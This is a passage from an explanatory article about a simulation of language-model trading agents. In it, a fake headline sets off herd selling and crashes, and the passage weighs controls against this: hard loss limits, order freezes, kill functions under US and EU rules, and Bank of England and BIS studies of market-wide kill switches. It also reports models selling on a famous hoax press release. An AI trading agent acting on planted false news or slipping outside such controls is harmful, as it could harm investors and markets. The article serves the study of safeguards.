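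A loss limit has to stop the agent from trading rather than sell its shares. When a stop-loss order, which sells automatically after a 3% loss, replaced the hard limit, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The first sales pushed other agents past their own limits, and those agents' sales triggered still more selling.

The controls also helped when the bad news was true. In runs where the share's real value fell by 8%, 400 agents without controls drove the price 10–11% below the new value. With the order freeze and hard limits, the price ended within 0.1% of that value.

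### From the simulation to real markets

The models' decisions are the best-supported part of the experiment. DeepSeek and Luna also sold in most cases when the headline reported a chief executive's resignation or a cut in the company's forecast. All three models sold every time they read the fake press release that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value in 16 minutes in 2000. But Luna nearly always held its shares after two other famous hoaxes, and usually replied that the news needed confirmation. The models saw only a short summary of the market, and an agent that could search for a second source might have sold less often.

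The number of agents needed for a crash doesn't carry over to real markets. It depends on how much the value traders buy, and when Wang and Saxena doubled that buying, 200 agents caused no crashes. Real buyers may withdraw in a panic or rush in to pick up cheap shares. The simulated stock was also thinly traded. In a market five times as deep, a crash took about 1,500 agents, all holding the same stock and following one model's decisions. The broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 agent-run accounts by September 2026, so 1,500 is about 1% of them, but nobody knows how many hold the same stock or use the same model.

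The comparison between controls is stronger evidence, because the researchers ran each control with the same random events. Across 15 versions of the market, the order freeze and hard limits together kept every fall within 1.1 percentage points of the level without agents. But every simulated agent obeyed the controls, and a real firm can impose them only on its own agents.

### Kill functions at trading firms

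Rules already require some of these controls for ordinary trading algorithms. In the US, SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with direct access to a market to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. Knight Capital was the first firm penalised under the rule. In August 2012, its software sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and the firm lost over $460 million.

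EU rules go further and require a "kill functionality". Under Article 12, in the chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems*, an investment firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses, and to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. In *Kill functionality* (2017), the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, calls an effective kill function essential for managing risk and keeping markets orderly. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, included in the handbook of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, requires exchanges to have one too. They use it, for example, when a technical problem prevents a firm from deleting its own orders or when the order book contains erroneous duplicates.

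A kill function alone would not have prevented the simulated headline crash. It cancels waiting orders, but an agent that sells its whole position in one order may have finished before anyone reacts. Each firm also sees only its own orders. If 400 agents belong to 40 brokers, each broker sees about ten sales, which may not look unusual. The duty to identify the algorithm behind each order is still useful, because a broker that wants to freeze only its agents has to know which orders came from them.

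Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents and found that they fall short of these rules. None described a way to stop trading without waiting for the language model. Seven had public code, and none of those enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. These are research prototypes, so commercial products may do better.

### The Bank of England's work on AI trading

No regulator in the sources above has a market-wide kill switch specifically for AI trading. The Bank of England is studying whether one is needed. In April 2026, it told members of Parliament that it was working with other central banks to test how agents might affect markets, with a focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

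Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said in her 30 June speech *Agents of change* that trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly (Breeden, 2026). If agents respond similarly to the same triggers, they could make prices more volatile in a crisis. The Bank can use its simulations to explore whether markets need safeguards similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would "limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause market meltdown".

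This is a research question rather than a proposed rule. Breeden did not say what would trigger such a switch, who would control it or whether it would stop all trading or only trading by AI. She also mentioned a different remedy, building public policy goals into the agents' objectives.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks, runs the simulations with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank as part of *Project Logos* (2026). Language-model agents act as portfolio managers in an artificial market. A BIS outline lists plans to compare them with simpler rule-based agents, find out what makes them act alike and test ways to change their behaviour. The project was still under way in June 2026.

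### The case against halts

Traders who expect a pause have a reason to sell before it starts, and their selling can trigger it. Economists call this the magnet effect. The best-known example is China in January 2016. A new circuit breaker stopped the stock market for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On 4 January, the market reached the first limit, reopened and reached the second within minutes. On 7 January, it closed for the day less than half an hour after opening, and the authorities then suspended the rule.

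The example doesn't show that every pause has this effect. Share prices were already falling, and the two limits were so close together that anyone who missed the first chance to sell had little time before the second. In the US figures, 89% of limit states end without a pause, so there is no sign of such a rush once a stock reaches its limit, but the figures don't cover what traders did before that point. The simulation didn't test for a rush either, because its agents didn't know about the pause rule and couldn't try to sell ahead of it.

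Trading can also move to venues that stay open. The US rule largely prevents this for shares by applying the same bands on every exchange, and the SEC has required the same for overnight trading. Crypto assets have no common rule, so an exchange that halts bitcoin trading may just send sellers elsewhere. Similarly, if one broker freezes its agents, other brokers' agents can keep selling. None of the simulations measured how much trading would move.

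Price limits can also delay justified price changes. The overnight bands will end at 4 a.m. so that prices can respond freely to company announcements made before the market opens. The exchanges nevertheless told the SEC in 2026 that they believe the daytime rule has reduced the harm from sudden price moves.

Controls on agents also cause false alarms. In an hour without any shock, the order freeze stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times, because the agents' own trades moved the price. Raising the trigger from three to five times normal variation reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5. With the looser trigger and the hard limits, the price fall after each shock stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the fall without agents.
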